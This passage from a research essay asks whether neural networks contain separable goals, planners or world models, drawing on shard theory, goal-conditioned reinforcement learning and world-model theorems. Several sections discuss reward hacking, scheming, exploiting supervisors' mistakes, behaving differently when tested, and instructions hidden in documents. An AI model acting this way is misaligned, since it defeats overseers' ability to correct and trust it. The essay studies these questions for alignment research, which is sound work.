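The weights must contain the information, since they determine everything the network does. If the two tasks require different answers, running a network on a few points shows which one it has learned. The experiment also compares separately trained networks, whereas separability concerns what happens when someone edits a single network. And networks that only sort points have no planner for a goal to be separate from. Still, the result suggests that researchers shouldn't expect to find goals in the same place in every network.

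Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a study of mice in which brain activity tracked the animals' progress through a task. They take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. But they also say the mice learned a general structure that can lead to several outcomes, and such a structure sounds reusable.

### Unfamiliar tasks

People who expect a general planner often reply that a bag of heuristics should fail on long, unfamiliar tasks, because no stored rule will fit the new situations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a failure to generalise. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers tested what it had learned about the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law. They concluded that the model behaved as if it had task-specific heuristics. However, *From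 Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that the reason for this failure was unclear, and argues that a transformer's inductive biases guide which world model it learns. The failure may therefore reflect how this model was set up more than a general limit on transformers.

*The behavioral selection model* makes a related argument about motivation. Suppose an AI enters a new training environment where none of its narrow motives apply, but it knows which actions would earn reward. Training will then strengthen whatever broader motive leads to those actions, such as a desire for reward. If this happens in many environments, broad motives will gain influence and narrow ones will lose it.

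But the essay also describes conditions under which a "kludge" of many motives could survive. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, so that one motive for each would be enough. Narrow responses also take less computation, as the table agent's look-ups do. Variety in training therefore matters a lot, as it did in the parameter count for mazes.

This reply works much better against a collection of reflexes than against shard theory. If shards share a general planner, the planner can work out the steps of an unfamiliar task whichever shard is active. The agent may still struggle if none of its shards supplies a suitable target.

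### Reflection and consistency

An agent with conflicting motives might also think about them and settle on a more unified set. Pope and Turner themselves expect the shards that plan ahead to gain control. For example, a health shard can keep someone out of the candy store, so the candy shard doesn't become active and reward no longer strengthens it.

Suppose an agent has a health shard and a candy shard, and follows each with probability proportional to e<sup>s</sup>, where s is the shard's strength. If they are equally strong, it follows each half the time. If the health shard's strength then rises by 3 and the candy shard's stays the same, the agent follows the candy shard less than 5% of the time. So shard theory allows for an agent that begins with many motives and ends up with something close to a single objective.

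Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide some evidence that more thinking doesn't automatically make AIs consistent. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias in its errors, while one whose answers differ between attempts has high variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". In several 2025 models, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend for hard questions was noisy.

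Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of future AIs on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure, error-incoherence, can't show whether a model has an objective separate from its knowledge of the world. A planning agent with such an objective would still have high error-incoherence if its model of the world were unreliable. Error-incoherence could also be low in an agent with a different motive for each context, if it did the same thing every time it faced the same task.

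### What the view predicts for interventions

Local influences may themselves be separable. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. It didn't fall further on the covered problems partly because other rules also supported the right answers. In layers 3 to 6 of the Othello network, deleting a pattern neuron lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average change of 0.03 points for other squares.

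*The behavioral selection model* suggests a way to measure such effects for motives. If someone can remove a pattern from a network, the pattern's influence in context c is

I(c) = KL(π<sub>edited</sub>(· | c) ‖ π<sub>original</sub>(· | c)),

where π gives the network's action probabilities and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. A shard should have a large influence in some contexts and almost none in others. A goal module should have a large influence wherever the agent's actions depend on what it is aiming for.

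If motivation is spread out, replacing one goal won't change a network's behaviour in every context. Researchers might remove a harmful motive in one context and leave similar motives untouched in others. The essay mentions a model built by Anthropic researchers that is motivated to reward hack (get a high score in unintended ways) when it writes code but behaves well in chat. More training on chat might do little to change its behaviour when coding.

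However, researchers can't tell from reward hacking alone which kind of motive is behind it. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, an AI might hack its tests because it wants reward, because it has a kludge of narrower motives, or because it is scheming towards another goal. To find out, researchers would have to edit the network or put it in situations where these motives lead to different actions.

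*The behavioral selection model* expects heuristics to become more general as models become more capable. But it argues that selection favours coherent behaviour only in the situations that arise in training, evaluation and deployment, so even a very capable AI need not be coherent everywhere. Belrose and Pope think the behaviour in an AI's training data is the best guide to the goals people will later attribute to it, although they leave open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Pope and Turner expect the order and timing of rewards to strongly affect which shards form and survive. They think developers would have more control over an AI's values by choosing its training experiences than by looking for one target to replace afterward.

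## The view that the goal is an input: goal-conditioned and multi-task training

Developers can also vary the target during training. Suppose the agent on the seven-by-seven grid receives the coordinates of a different square in each episode and earns reward only for reaching that square. To do well, it has to use the coordinates. The result is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which takes the situation s and a goal g as inputs and chooses an action a. Anyone can then send the agent somewhere new by entering new coordinates, without looking inside the network.

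This suggests a position between Wentworth's view and shard theory. Training on many goals separates the goal from the agent's competence, because the goal is supplied from outside. The rest of the agent could be a planner or a large look-up table. The agent may or may not also have an objective of its own that stays the same whatever goal it is given.

### Universal value functions

A value function V(s) estimates how much reward an agent can expect from situation s onward. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained single networks to estimate V(s, g), the value of situation s when the goal is g. An agent that has this kind of estimate for each available action can pursue any goal by taking the action with the highest value for that goal. Schaul and colleagues assume that a new goal changes the reward but not how the world responds to actions,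 so much of what the network learns for one goal is useful for others.

In their main design, one network turns the situation into a short list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and a simple formula combines the two lists into a value. To train it, the researchers made a table of known values with a row for each situation and a column for each goal. They found short lists for the rows and columns that reproduced the table when multiplied together, then trained the two networks to output these lists. In a maze with four rooms, a version with only three numbers per list captured much of the structure. One number seemed to distinguish corners from the middle of a room, and the other two seemed to encode which room it was.

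Schaul and colleagues scored an agent's behaviour on new goals from 0% for random moves to 100% for perfect play. After training on a random half of the goals in a single room, the agent pursued the other half reasonably well. But after training only on goals in three of four rooms, it scored 24% on goals in the fourth. The network had encountered situations in that room, but never as goals. Its goal input was as separate from everything else as before, but the agent still couldn't competently pursue the new goals it was given.

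### Relabelling failed attempts

An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal it receives, so it gets little reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed, not that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

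In their method, the agent tries to reach a goal, and the training program stores each step of the attempt. The program also stores copies in which it replaces the goal with something the agent did achieve and recalculates the reward. If we send the grid agent to column 6, row 2 and it wanders to column 3, row 5, it gets no reward, but its moves are a successful route to column 3, row 5. The program can relabel the attempt because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions lead to.

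Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on a row of switches, which the agent flipped one at a time to match a target pattern. With 40 switches there are over a trillion patterns, so an agent almost never finds the right one by chance. The standard algorithm handled up to 13 switches, and relabelling raised this to 50. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. It learned none of these tasks without relabelling, but with relabelling it did all three almost perfectly.

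They also trained the arm with the same goal in every episode, and it learned more slowly than when the goals varied, so they recommend training on several goals even if only one matters. This is a kind of capability pressure towards a separate goal, but it works through the developers, who add a goal input because it makes training easier. It isn't evidence that gradient descent would create such an input by itself.

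### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, make the goal a separate term in the formula for reward. They describe each step the agent takes by a list of features φ, such as how much food and how much water it obtained. The goal is a list of weights w that specifies how much each feature is worth, so the reward for a step is φ·w (multiply the matching entries and add the results). A hungry animal would have a high weight on food, and a thirsty one a high weight on water.

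The successor features ψ(s, a) are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

Suppose an animal at a fork predicts ψ(left) = (0.9, 0.2) and ψ(right) = (0.3, 0.8), where the first number is food and the second is water. If it is only hungry, its goal is w = (1, 0). Left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 0.3, so it goes left. If it is somewhat more thirsty than hungry, its goal changes to w = (0.4, 0.6), but its predictions stay the same. Left is now worth 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 and right is worth 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60, so it goes right.

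However, what the animal can expect after going left depends on what it does next. The full definition is

ψ<sup>π</sup>(s, a) = E[φ<sub>1</sub> + γφ<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>φ<sub>3</sub> + …],

where π is the policy that the agent follows after action a, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later steps. Perhaps ψ(left) = (0.9, 0.2) because the animal learned it while looking for food. There may be a well further along the left path, so that an animal looking for water would get (0.5, 0.9) by going left. With w = (0.4, 0.6), that is worth 0.20 + 0.54 = 0.74, and left is the better choice after all. The animal goes right because its predictions assume the habits of a hungry animal. So the formula separates the goal only partially, because an old goal is still built into ψ through the policy.

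Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies, each learned for a different goal. Given new weights, the agent evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. They prove that the resulting loss, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ<sub>max</sub> × distance from w to the nearest trained goal + ε),

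where φ<sub>max</sub> is the largest size of the features in one step and ε is the error in the stored values. This guarantee can be very weak. If γ = 0.9, φ<sub>max</sub> = 1 and the animal has trained only on pure hunger and pure thirst, the bound for w = (0.4, 0.6) is about 11.3 even with no errors, while the most it could possibly earn is about 7.2. In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and its performance on the other 8 improved as well.

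### Forward-backward representations

Someone has to choose the features in φ or train a network to find them, and the agent can't pursue a goal that the features leave out. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, tried to remove this limit and the need for a library of policies. Their agent first explores without any reward and learns two functions, F and B. F describes where an action is likely to lead, and B describes how to get to a situation. The product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how much the agent will visit situation s′ if it takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy for goal z.

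To set a new goal, the user multiplies the reward for each situation by that situation's B and averages the results, which gives the goal vector z. If the goal is to reach one place, z is the B of that place, and the user can subtract the B of any place the agent should avoid. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest F(s, a, z)·z, without planning. Touati and Ollivier prove that with perfect training, this is the best policy for every reward function.

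But z is also an input to F, so the agent's predictions still depend on its goal. A single network now covers all the policies that Barreto and colleagues stored separately. The user can change the goal without changing the rest of the agent. However, the rest does not divide into a world model and a planner, because F predicts what will happen assuming the agent already acts well for goal z.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that training can be perfect for every reward function only if z has at least as many numbers as there are pairs of situation and action. That is 49 × 4 = 196 for the small grid and infinitely many for a robot that moves continuously. With fewer, the agent's estimates of the best achievable value can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. F and the policy also depend on each other while both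 are changing, and in a test problem with only three situations, the method had not converged after 100,000 training steps. A simpler version, which learns predictions for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once, did converge, and it performed 24% better on average across ten sets of benchmark tasks. Neither version did well at reaching specified goals. On the six sets of tasks that involve this, none of the seven methods compared scored above 34 out of 100.

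Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, divide the errors of such agents into three kinds. An agent may fail to find the best policy for a goal, its goal vector may misdescribe the reward, or its learned predictions may be inaccurate. A library of policies has the first kind of error if no stored policy suits the new goal. A network that takes the goal as an input avoids this, but has to make accurate predictions for goals it has rarely practised. In a small maze where they could calculate each error exactly, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods' total errors were similar but came from different sources.

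### How well such agents reach new goals

Much of the recent work on generalisation concerns "stitching", which *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) describes as solving new combinations of familiar situations and goals. Suppose an agent has seen one route from the kitchen to the garage and another from the bedroom to the garden, and both cross the hall. It should be able to get from the kitchen to the garden, even though no example shows that route.

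Agents that learn by imitating examples are often bad at combining routes they have seen into new ones. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) attributes this to their training, which doesn't update the value of each situation from the value of the next, as many reinforcement learning methods do to combine routes. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), an imitation-trained agent with a goal input did moderately well on new combinations in small mazes but struggled in larger ones, where the routes are longer. Adding artificially generated goals to the training data improved such agents.

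Breaking the task into subgoals also helps. *MSPR* (2026) compares methods on five tasks for which no single training example is long enough to reach the goal. Given exact positions, the only method that chose subgoals averaged 87 out of 100, and the best of the others averaged 61. Given images, the averages were 57 and 49. This fits Wentworth's argument that a planner should accept many targets because it has to solve subproblems, although here the designers built in the use of subgoals.

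A goal input can also work well without search over plans. In *INTACT*, Sun, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a world model together with a network that receives an image of the goal and outputs actions. The network succeeded in 95.6% of attempts on four simulated tasks. Searching through 9,000 candidate plans with the same world model succeeded in 80.9% and took over 300 times as long. On a real robot, in scenes absent from training, the network succeeded 60% of the time. So people can retarget a system that has no inner search of the kind Wentworth describes, at least on fairly short tasks that resemble its training.

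Larger networks are better at pursuing the goals they are given. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth of goal-conditioned networks from the usual 4 layers to as many as 1,024, and performance rose 2- to 50-fold, depending on the task. Much of the gain came in sudden jumps. With 4 layers, a simulated humanoid fell or threw itself towards its target; with 16, it walked there upright; and with 256, it learned to vault over a wall in the way. These gains are evidence of greater skill, but a more skilful agent need not be better at kinds of goals left out of its training. In Schaul and colleagues' maze, the obstacle was the choice of training goals, so a deeper network trained on the same three rooms might still do badly in the fourth.

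### A prompt as the goal

Language models that follow instructions also take the goal as an input. Given an instruction g and the rest of the text so far s, the model assigns a probability π(a | s, g) to each possible next word a. Developers train the model on a wide variety of tasks, each with its own instruction, so the model has to use the instruction to do well. A user who changes "summarise this contract" to "find the loopholes in this contract" gives the model a different goal without changing its weights.

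The prompt differs from a pair of coordinates in two ways. First, it can express far more goals, including many that nobody wrote down during training, because new instructions are mostly built from familiar words and ideas. Second, the instruction arrives in the same stream of text as the contract rather than through a separate input, so a sentence hidden in the contract can also act as an instruction. The model has to work out which words specify its goal, and its weights determine how it does this.

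More generally, every goal-conditioned policy has some fixed ways of responding to goals. The grid agent's goal input is only a set of coordinates, so its weights determine whether it hurries, which squares it avoids on the way and what it does after it arrives. Likewise, developers train chat models to refuse some requests however the user phrases them. They intend this disposition to stay the same whatever the prompt, even though prompts work very well as goal inputs for other requests.

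### Biases that no goal input changes

The animal at the fork shows how a fixed bias can coexist with a separable goal. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest ψ(s, a)·w + b(s, a), where b is a learned bias that doesn't depend on the goal. If the weights in w are never negative and add up to 1, ψ(s, a)·w favours left over right by at most 0.6, when w = (1, 0). A bias of 0.7 towards the right therefore makes the animal go right whatever its goal is. Elsewhere, b is zero and the animal does exactly what w specifies, so someone who tested it only there would conclude that w was its whole objective.

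Training can produce such biases because it only penalises errors that occur during training. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Suppose the commanded square on the grid was always in columns 4 to 7 during training. An agent might then follow the rule "go to the commanded square, but treat columns 1 to 3 as column 4", which earns full reward in training. If it is later told to go to column 2, row 6, it walks efficiently to column 4, row 6 and stops. The goal input can send the agent to any of the 28 squares in columns 4 to 7, but to none of the other 21. Mini and colleagues' maze network had a milder version of this problem.

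The way an agent represents goals can also limit which goals it can be given. Touati and Ollivier note that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. For a version of Ms. Pac-Man, they deliberately trained B only on the player's position. A user who wanted this agent to keep the ghosts in one corner could express that goal only to the extent that it correlated with the player's position.

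Training on more goals removes many of these biases. If commanded squares had appeared in every column, the rule about columns 1 to 3 would have reduced the agent's reward. But a bias that never reduces reward on any training goal can survive, however many goals there are. Such biases include some standing objectives. An agent whose goal is reward will also read the coordinates and go to the commanded square, because that is where the reward is. It uses the coordinates as information about where to find reward, not as its final target, and training on more squares only makes it better at using them. It would behave differently from an agent that simply pursues the commanded square only if it could get reward some other way.

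### Whether prompts would still redirect far more capable systems

The strongest models now often solve hard problems by writing out many attempts and judging them, either by the standard in the prompt or with an external checker such as a program that verifies proofs. People who expect prompts to keep working can cite this as evidence. If more and more capability comes from this process, much of it can be redirected by replacing the prompt or the checker, which is easy to do and doesn't require finding a goal inside the network.

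Sceptics accept that this is true of current models and probably of the next ones, but they object to extending it to systems far more capable than people. If such a system still did whatever its prompt specified, it would never have begun scheming or learned to exploit its supervisors' mistakes. Those are the main problems that plans like Wentworth's are meant to solve, so anyone who assumes that prompts will keep working has largely assumed that there was no serious alignment problem. That could be true, but the success of prompting so far is weak evidence for it, because a model that followed prompts only as a means to something else would have behaved the same way.

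The dispute depends partly on what a more capable system could do instead of following its prompt. The agent that wants reward has no alternative on a seven-by-seven grid. A system that could alter its own grading might have one, and more capable systems tend to have more such options. But developers can train and test on situations where following the prompt and getting reward require different actions, which would reveal the difference between these motives and give training a chance to remove the wrong one. This works only for the alternatives that developers think of, and only if the system can't tell it is being tested.

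## Does competence force a network to contain a world model, a planner or a goal?

Most of the evidence so far comes from particular networks or from arguments about which networks training favours. A theorem could cover every system that performs well enough, however it was trained. Several recent theorems show that a broadly competent system must contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict the results of its actions. None of them shows that it must also contain a planner or a goal of its own.

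### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within bounds, as a thermostat does with temperature. The theorem influenced control theory and cognitive science, but it proves much less than its title suggests.

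*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby's theorem relies on strong assumptions to conclude that a regulator which keeps outcomes as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed response as a model. Suppose a machine has to keep the light in a room constant, and closing the shutters makes the room dark whatever the weather. A machine that always closes the shutters does this perfectly. It has a fixed response to each kind of weather, so under their interpretation it counts as a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about the weather.

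*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have also objected to the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness" in Conant and Ashby's theorem. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) says the theorem's proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex.

Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that covers all of them. If an agent can keep itself or its surroundings within an acceptable range, an observer can always describe it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as it senses new information. But the beliefs may be trivial. An observer could say that the shutter machine believes the weather might be anything. Keeping one quantity steady is too easy a task to guarantee that a system contains much information. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, much as goals do in Rajcic and Søgaard's account.

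### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues' own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals. Their example is a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot attempts the repair only if that is more likely to succeed, so an observer can learn something about the repair's chance of success from the robot's choice.

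The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P<sub>ss′</sub>(a). These probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Each subgoal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or at some later time. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve.

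Suppose the seven-by-seven grid is icy. A step to the right from column 3, row 5 works 70% of the time, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the agent an either-or goal, for some number k:

- move up first, then try the icy step ten times and succeed at most k times; or
- move down first, then try the icy step ten times and succeed more than k times.

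The agent can take any amount of time to return to the icy square between attempts. It can't control how often the step works, so it can only use its first move to choose the more likely option. If k is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so the agent should move down. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it should move up. The experimenter tries every k from 0 to 10, finds that the agent switches from down to up at k = 7, and estimates the probability as 7/10.

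An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the less likely option only if that option is at least half as likely as the other. At k = 5 the chances are 15% and 85%, so it has to move down, and at k = 8 they are reversed, so it has to move up. It must therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the experimenter's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one subgoal for the first move and two for each attempt. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

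|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, if the agent is perfect. If δ = 0.5, the limit rises only to √(0.5/50) = 0.10.

Even a poor agent's choices reveal a lot if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001, the limit is again about 0.07. Over many attempts, the number of successes is nearly always close to the average, so for most values of k, one option is almost certain to work and the other almost certain to fail. An agent that succeeds at even a tenth of the best possible rate therefore has to choose correctly for those values.

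Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01 and n = 101, even a perfect agent has an error limit of 0.014, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without any information about whether the event ever happens. This could matter a great deal if the event is a disaster.

### Short-term goals and single goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only myopic goals, which they must achieve with their next action, need no world model. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each target, not how likely that action is to work. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is equally good, whatever that effect is. So an experimenter can't rule out any value of P from 0 to 1 from a perfect myopic agent's choices alone.

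The number of goals matters as well as their depth. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a table that gives the best action for a single goal has 20 entries. There are 5<sup>20</sup> possible tables, so the agent's table carries at most about 46 bits. That is far too little to determine the world's 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities with any accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the table agent with one fixed destination, even though that agent plans many steps of movement correctly.

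Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world of this size. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then used a simplified set of either-or goals to recover the transition probabilities. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the best-trained agents' error only slightly, to 0.031, probably because the agents' own information was imperfect.

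All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method worked anyway. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment is good evidence that someone can recover a world model from an agent's choices, but not evidence that a network without a built-in model would develop one.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven ability

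The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Allowing random choices weakens the guarantee. An agent that answers every either-or question by flipping a coin has a failure rate of 0.5, and its answers reveal nothing, so the new theorem requires δ to be below 0.5. For a perfect agent with P = 0.5 and n = 101, the new theorem limits the error to about 0.11, compared with 0.07 under the original.

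The result for hidden states holds even if the agent can't see anything, because the either-or goals set no time limit. The agent has to work out which option is more likely before it makes its first move. After that, it can wander at random and will eventually make all the attempts it needs. So an agent can be perfect at these goals, and contain the information that the theorem requires, while doing almost no planning.

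Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick. He points out that if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the hidden state, an agent that always observes the same thing needs no information about the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav address this kind of case in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. If an experimenter can reset the environment and question the agent repeatedly from the same point, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Approximate resets add only a small error.

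Another assumption is that the agent performs well on every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this becomes more demanding as n grows. It proves that if an agent follows a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that is 95% as good as possible at one step is only 49% as good as possible at a goal that requires 14 such steps in a row.

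Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's information one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An agent that shops online might be accurate about logging in and checking out but badly wrong about pages it never needs. For a transition that passes the check, their error limit shrinks roughly as 1/n, instead of 1/√n, when failures are rare. But the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it is more useful for auditing an agent in a familiar environment than for learning about an unfamiliar one.

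If world models are fragmentary, that also limits how far anyone could retarget an agent. A new goal might depend on transitions the agent has no reliable information about, and the agent would then pursue that goal badly even with a perfect planner.

### What an agent has to remember

Wentworth calls a result a "selection theorem" if it derives facts about a system's internal structure from the fact that some process selected the system for good performance. Nayebi (2026) proves several in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. These theorems assume good performance only on average, and they allow random choices and hidden states.

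Nayebi's agents make bets. The experimenter names a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets for or against that result before carrying out the actions. Regret is the fraction of the best achievable success rate that the agent loses. Suppose the result has a 75% chance, but the agent bets against it 30% of the time. It wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of its bets when it could have won 75%, so its regret is 0.2. In general, if the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, and the chance of the result differs from one half by m, then

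regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

An agent with low average regret must therefore usually bet correctly, except where the result is close to a coin flip.

These bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. An agent makes the same bet on a result with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. To learn more, the experimenter can let the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds. With ten lotteries whose odds are evenly spaced from 5% to 95%, a perfect agent's choices reveal each probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

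Nayebi then asks what the agent has to remember. Suppose it is looking at a closed box, having earlier seen someone either put a coin in or take the coin out. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way in both and be wrong in one of them. Even if it randomises, its chances of making the wrong bet in the two cases add up to 1. When each correct bet has at least a 75% chance of winning, the agent's average regret over the two cases is at least 1/3. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases.

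### What "informational modularity" requires

One of Nayebi's results has a name that suggests a network with separate parts. It concerns tests that fall into several blocks, for example some about whether doors are open and others about what is in boxes. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of tests in block i. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the probability that, for a random pair of histories and a random test from block i, the agent's memory treats the two histories as the same although the test calls for opposite bets. Only bets whose chance of winning is at least ½ + γ count. The corollary on informational modularity is

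q<sub>i</sub> ≤ 2 × regret / (p<sub>i</sub> × c), where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With two equal blocks, each p<sub>i</sub> is 0.5. If γ = 0.25, then c = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For an agent with an average regret of 0.01 over the pairs of histories, q<sub>i</sub> can be at most 0.02/(0.5 × 0.67) = 0.06. So in each block, the agent's memory loses a relevant distinction in at most 6% of cases. The guarantee is much weaker for rare blocks. If tests about boxes made up 1% of the total, the limit would be 3, which is no constraint, because a probability can't exceed 1.

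This doesn't require the memory to have separate parts. An agent could store a single number: 0 if the door is closed and the box is empty, 1 if the door is closed and the box is full, 2 if the door is open and the box is empty, and 3 if the door is open and the box is full. This memory keeps every distinction that either block tests, so q<sub>i</sub> is zero for both. But it has no door part that someone could remove while leaving a box part.

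Nayebi infers that modular specialisation should appear in capable systems whatever their architecture. The corollary supports this only if "modular" means that the memory keeps the information each block needs. A network can do that even if all its units are connected to each other, so the corollary gives no reason to expect structural modularity.

Another corollary comes closer to the idea of an internal goal, but it shows only that an agent must track one more fact about the world. If the world switches between regimes, and the correct bet on the same test depends on the current regime, then a low-regret agent must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares the variable that tracks the regime to an emotion. In the proof, however, the regime matters only because it changes how likely a result is. An agent can track whether it is the rainy season without preferring rain to sunshine, or having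 any other preference that persists from one task to the next.

### Why these theorems don't produce a planner or an objective

All these theorems give the agent its goal as an input. The policy has the form π(a | h, g), where h is the agent's history and g is a goal or bet that the experimenter chooses, as in goal-conditioned training. Nayebi's memory is likewise a function of the history alone, and the goal is a separate input. This separation is a choice of notation, not a finding about networks, because we can write any goal-conditioned policy this way by letting the memory be the complete history.

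Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older problems. Planning means working out a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out the goal from a world model and a policy. Their method works out the world model from a policy and a goal. It can't also discover the agent's goal, because the experimenter has to specify the goal to interpret the agent's choices. An agent that follows instructions only to get reward would give the same answers to the either-or questions as an agent whose only aim is to follow instructions.

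The theorems don't imply that the agent plans either. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. An agent could be an enormous table with an entry for every either-or goal and every history. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, with 50 attempts per goal, the experimenter could work out the transition probabilities from about 100,000 first moves in the table, so the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense. But it runs no search and stores no probabilities that someone could correct in one place.

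The compression argument gives some reason to expect a network of limited size to store the 2,000 probabilities and calculate all 100,000 first moves from them. But that argument is separate from the theorems, and it is only weak evidence for a planner here, because the agent can move at random after its first move.

### What a theorem about structure would need to show

A theorem that assumes only facts about behaviour cannot prove that a system contains a planner, because the original table agent and planner agent satisfy exactly the same behavioural conditions. To exclude the table, the theorem would need another premise, such as a limit on the network's size or an assumption about how training works. It would then have to show that the remaining networks reuse one procedure for different targets and, separately, that they are retargetable.

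A theorem about objectives would also have to show that a network with a goal input has a standing objective of its own. This would require premises about what the network does when it receives no goal, or when following its instructions conflicts with something else it could achieve. The theorem would then have to rule out that the network has a collection of shards instead of a single objective.

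In agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency, Altair's question about when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure is called the agent-structure problem. Scott Garrabrant posed a version of it in 2019, and Wentworth later proposed treating it as a selection theorem, which would establish whether systems selected for behaving like agents also have the structure of agents. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* came out of a project that was too short to find and prove such a theorem. *Agent structure problem*, a summary, describes the problem as a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning researchers have yet to agree on a precise statement to prove.

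According to the companion page *Behavior versus structure*, a system that acts like an agent on tested inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with the structure of an agent should act like one generally. This is a strong reason to want such a theorem, although Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a planner may keep planning in unfamiliar situations and still fail if its world model is wrong about them.

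The conjecture could survive the look-up table counterexample if it allowed the agent-like structure to be in a system's history. Something had to work out the table's entries, and perhaps that process was an agent. But every trained network has an optimiser in its history, the training algorithm, so this version of the conjecture could hold even for a network that contains no planner and no objective.

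Another approach is to claim only that systems that behave like agents probably have the structure of agents. This claim needs a precise definition of "probably", and Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments suggests that we can't get one by counting possible networks. A proof would have to account for how gradient descent moves through the space of weights, and none of the theorems about world models does this.

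## Does pressure for consistent choices create an internal objective?

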